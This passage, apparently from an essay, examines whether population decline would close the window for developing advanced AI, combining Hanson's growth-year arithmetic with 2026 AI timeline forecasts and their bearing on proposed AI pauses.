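With *D* = 20 and *H* = 60, the logarithm is exactly 2, so an endless decline yields as much innovation as 40 more years of growth. Hanson uses 23.9 years for *D*, roughly the economy's doubling time since 1980, which raises the equivalent to 43 years. Adding the 30 years he allows before the peak gives 73 years.

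These are not calendar years. Call the innovation from one year of ordinary growth a growth-year. Until the peak, the world gets one growth-year every calendar year, but afterwards each takes longer than the last. With a halving time of 60 years, the decline looks like this:

| Calendar years after the peak | Economy compared with its peak | Growth-years of innovation since the peak |
|---|---|---|
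| 20 | 79% | 14 |
| 50 | 56% | 26 |
| 100 | 31% | 34 |
| 200 | 10% | 41 |
| No limit | Approaches zero | 43 |

Several readers of Overcoming Bias objected to the claim that innovation "grinds to a halt", correctly noting that an economy at half its peak size would still innovate in any particular year, only more slowly. But total innovation never passes 43 growth-years, however long people keep trying, for much the same reason that technology has a ceiling in Jones's model.

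If building advanced AI takes less innovation than a shrinking population will still produce, the decline only delays it. If it takes more, advanced AI won't arrive until the economy grows again.

### How much of the window a delay uses up

Hanson's estimate of 30 years until the population peaks, counted from now, is close to Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's date of 2056. The last row of the next table uses the UN's date of 2084 instead.

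| Halving time after the peak | Peak | Growth-years left | Share used by a 5-year delay | Share used by a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | In 30 years | 58 | 9% | 74% |
| 60 years | In 30 years | 73 | 7% | 61% |
| 120 years | In 30 years | 92 | 5% | 49% |
| 60 years | 2084 | 100 | 5% | 50% |

In the first three rows, a fifty-year delay loses only 43 to 45 growth-years, because its last twenty years fall after the peak, when innovation is slower.

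The shares in the table are upper limits for most proposed pauses, because they are calculated as if nothing invented during a delay would be useful for AI. During a pause on frontier AI, people could still improve power stations, factories and probably chips, all of which would help when work resumed.

Hanson's estimate could also be wrong in either direction. He uses population as a stand-in for the economy, but as one of his readers pointed out, output per person can keep rising while the population falls. If output per person rose by 1.2% a year, it would roughly offset a population that halves every 60 years, and the economy would not shrink until that growth slowed. On the other hand, Hanson assumes the economy grows at full speed until it peaks. Growth would more likely slow before then, which would leave less innovation than he calculates.

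The shares understate the effect of a delay when AI is very hard to build. In the row with 73 growth-years left, a five-year delay moves AI from two years away to seven if it needs two more growth-years. If it needs 50, the same delay moves it from 63 years away to 78, because the lost work has to be made up in a shrinking economy. If it needs 70, it would arrive in about 208 years without the delay, and a five-year delay would make it miss the window.

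### How close is advanced AI?

Hanson wrote that it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by his deadline. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he said that by default he expected a decline lasting several centuries, with only "off chances" of human-level AI or much longer lives coming first. In an older post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a jump to far faster economic growth sometime in the next few centuries. If AI took that long, it could easily arrive after his deadline.

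Evidence from late 2026 suggests that advanced AI may arrive long before population decline could close the window for building it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

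That result has a wide margin of error. Lorica reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

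Several forecasters still moved their dates forward within two weeks of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues now see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless someone deliberately slows it down. Nikola Jurkovic's updated *orienting to 3 year agi timelines* gives a median date of around the end of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Jurkovic defines as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. A newer post by Jurkovic suggests early 2028 for superintelligence. These forecasts are not independent, since all rely heavily on METR's report.

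A larger survey from the spring gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that beats a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave a median date of 2047.

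The panel answered in April and May, before it could see METR's findings. Its members may also be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a good reason to give the later dates less weight, though forecasters who misjudged the next benchmark could still be right about how long it takes to automate a whole profession.

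Which view is right hardly affects the deadline. The next table counts from the start of 2027 and assumes a peak 30 years later, a halving time of 60 years, and no useful work during a delay.

| When AI arrives without a delay | Growth-years to spare | To spare after a 5-year delay | To spare after a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 72 | 67 | 28 |
| 2050 | 50 | 45 | 6 |
| 2065 | 36 | 31 | None (8 too few) |

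Even if advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2065, the experts' late date, a five-year delay would leave more than 30 years of growth to spare. Plan A's ten-year delay would leave at least 26.

Hanson has not said whether recent progress changes his view. His 2026 case against an AI pause, *this time is always different*, doesn't use the deadline argument. He argues instead that regions which blocked big changes have usually done badly, and that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. He also says no committee has ever had the power to hold a change back until it seemed good and then let it through. (The scientists who paused gene-splicing in 1974 came fairly close, though on a much smaller scale.) When readers of Overcoming Bias asked whether he now expected AI sooner, he answered, "I said nothing about timescales here."

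### Could a shrinking world restart AI development?

Suppose companies stopped one growth-year short of human-level AI and started again a century later. With a 60-year halving time, the economy would be at 45% of its peak and innovation at less than a fifth of its old speed. If people still had the skills and equipment, they could still finish the last growth-year of work in five or six calendar years.

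They would also have AI to help them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, estimates how much more work each Anthropic researcher must now be doing if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast.
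2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about twelvefold. A tenfold gain in labor would make up for losing nine-tenths of the researchers, which would take about 200 years if their number halved every 60 years.

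At least in AI research, this badly weakens the link between people and ideas that Hanson's argument needs, but doesn't break it. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported much smaller savings. Cotra also notes that the gain in labor has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed, which unchanged models could not provide. The extra labor is also of little use without computers to run it on.

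A shrinking world would probably struggle most with making chips. Hanson expects a shrinking economy to lose economies of scale, which make advanced chips affordable. If designing a chip and building a factory for it cost $50 billion and customers buy 50 million chips, each chip must bring in $1,000 to cover those costs. If sales fall by half, each must bring in $2,000. Hanson thinks firms would respond by choosing methods with lower setup costs and higher running costs, and by patching up or abandoning complex systems instead of rebuilding them. Chipmakers could then return to older, less advanced manufacturing processes.

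One reader replied that demand depends more on wealth and ambition than on population size. Even a hundred people, each controlling a vast number of robots, might want production on an enormous scale. The example is fanciful, but data centers already buy advanced chips in quantities that have little to do with population size.

The decline would also be slow. If population peaked at 9 billion and immediately began to halve every 60 years, it would be about 7.1 billion after twenty years, roughly the same as in 2012, and about 4 billion after seventy years, as in 1974. The world made very advanced chips in 2012, but its workforce was younger, and the countries that now make the best chips are shrinking faster than the world as a whole. Taiwan and South Korea are among the East Asian countries whose populations could eventually fall by more than two-thirds in fifty years. Chipmakers would therefore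 have to train workers elsewhere, but they would have time to do so.

Even if the world missed the window, Hanson doesn't think the decline would last forever. Like Fernandez-Villaverde, he points to people who have many children, in his case insular groups such as the Amish and some Orthodox Jews. A group of one million that doubled every 25 years would reach 8 billion in about 325 years. Innovation would pick up only once the economy had regained its old size, and later still if these groups had no interest in technology. Artificial wombs or radically longer lives might end the decline sooner, but Hanson notes that people would also have to invent those before the window closes.

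A missed deadline would therefore postpone advanced AI by centuries, and everyone alive today would forfeit it.

### When the deadline would matter

The deadline matters if a pause is very long. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2050, a fifty-year halt starting now would leave six growth-years to spare, but the last 23 growth-years of work would take place in a shrinking economy and finish around 2188, a delay of about 138 years. Supporters of a halt lasting decades need an answer to this. They can reasonably say that AI looks much closer than 2050, or that the halt would allow work on specialized AI and chips. Supporters of a short pause also need an answer if it has a real chance of becoming permanent.

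Population decline could also matter during a short pause if AI turned out to be far harder to build than it looks. With 73 growth-years left, a five-year delay changes the outcome only if AI needs between 68 and 73 more. If it needs fewer, it arrives despite the delay, and if it needs more, it would have missed the window anyway. Sixty-eight growth-years is roughly all the innovation since the late 1950s, when AI research was just beginning.

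One of Sumner's three scenarios for the future is a dramatic slowdown in AI, but he can attribute it only to "some hard to specify reason". The most plausible reason may be that AI does much better on clean tasks than on messy ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists this gap as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. It describes attempts to measure the gap, for example by having AI managers run a real café and shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If models kept failing at that kind of work however well they did on tests, the forecasts that put AGI later would look much more plausible.

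Even the cautious forecasts imply only a small chance that a five-year delay would make the world miss the window for building advanced AI. The median expert's 80% forecast leaves a 20% chance that the panel won't agree AGI exists by 2100. On Hanson's path with a 60-year halving time, about 20 growth-years would remain in 2100. If the whole 20% were spread evenly across them, a five-year delay would raise the chance of missing the window by about five percentage points. The real increase should be well below that, because part of the 20% covers cases where AGI needs far more innovation than the world has left or can't be built at all.
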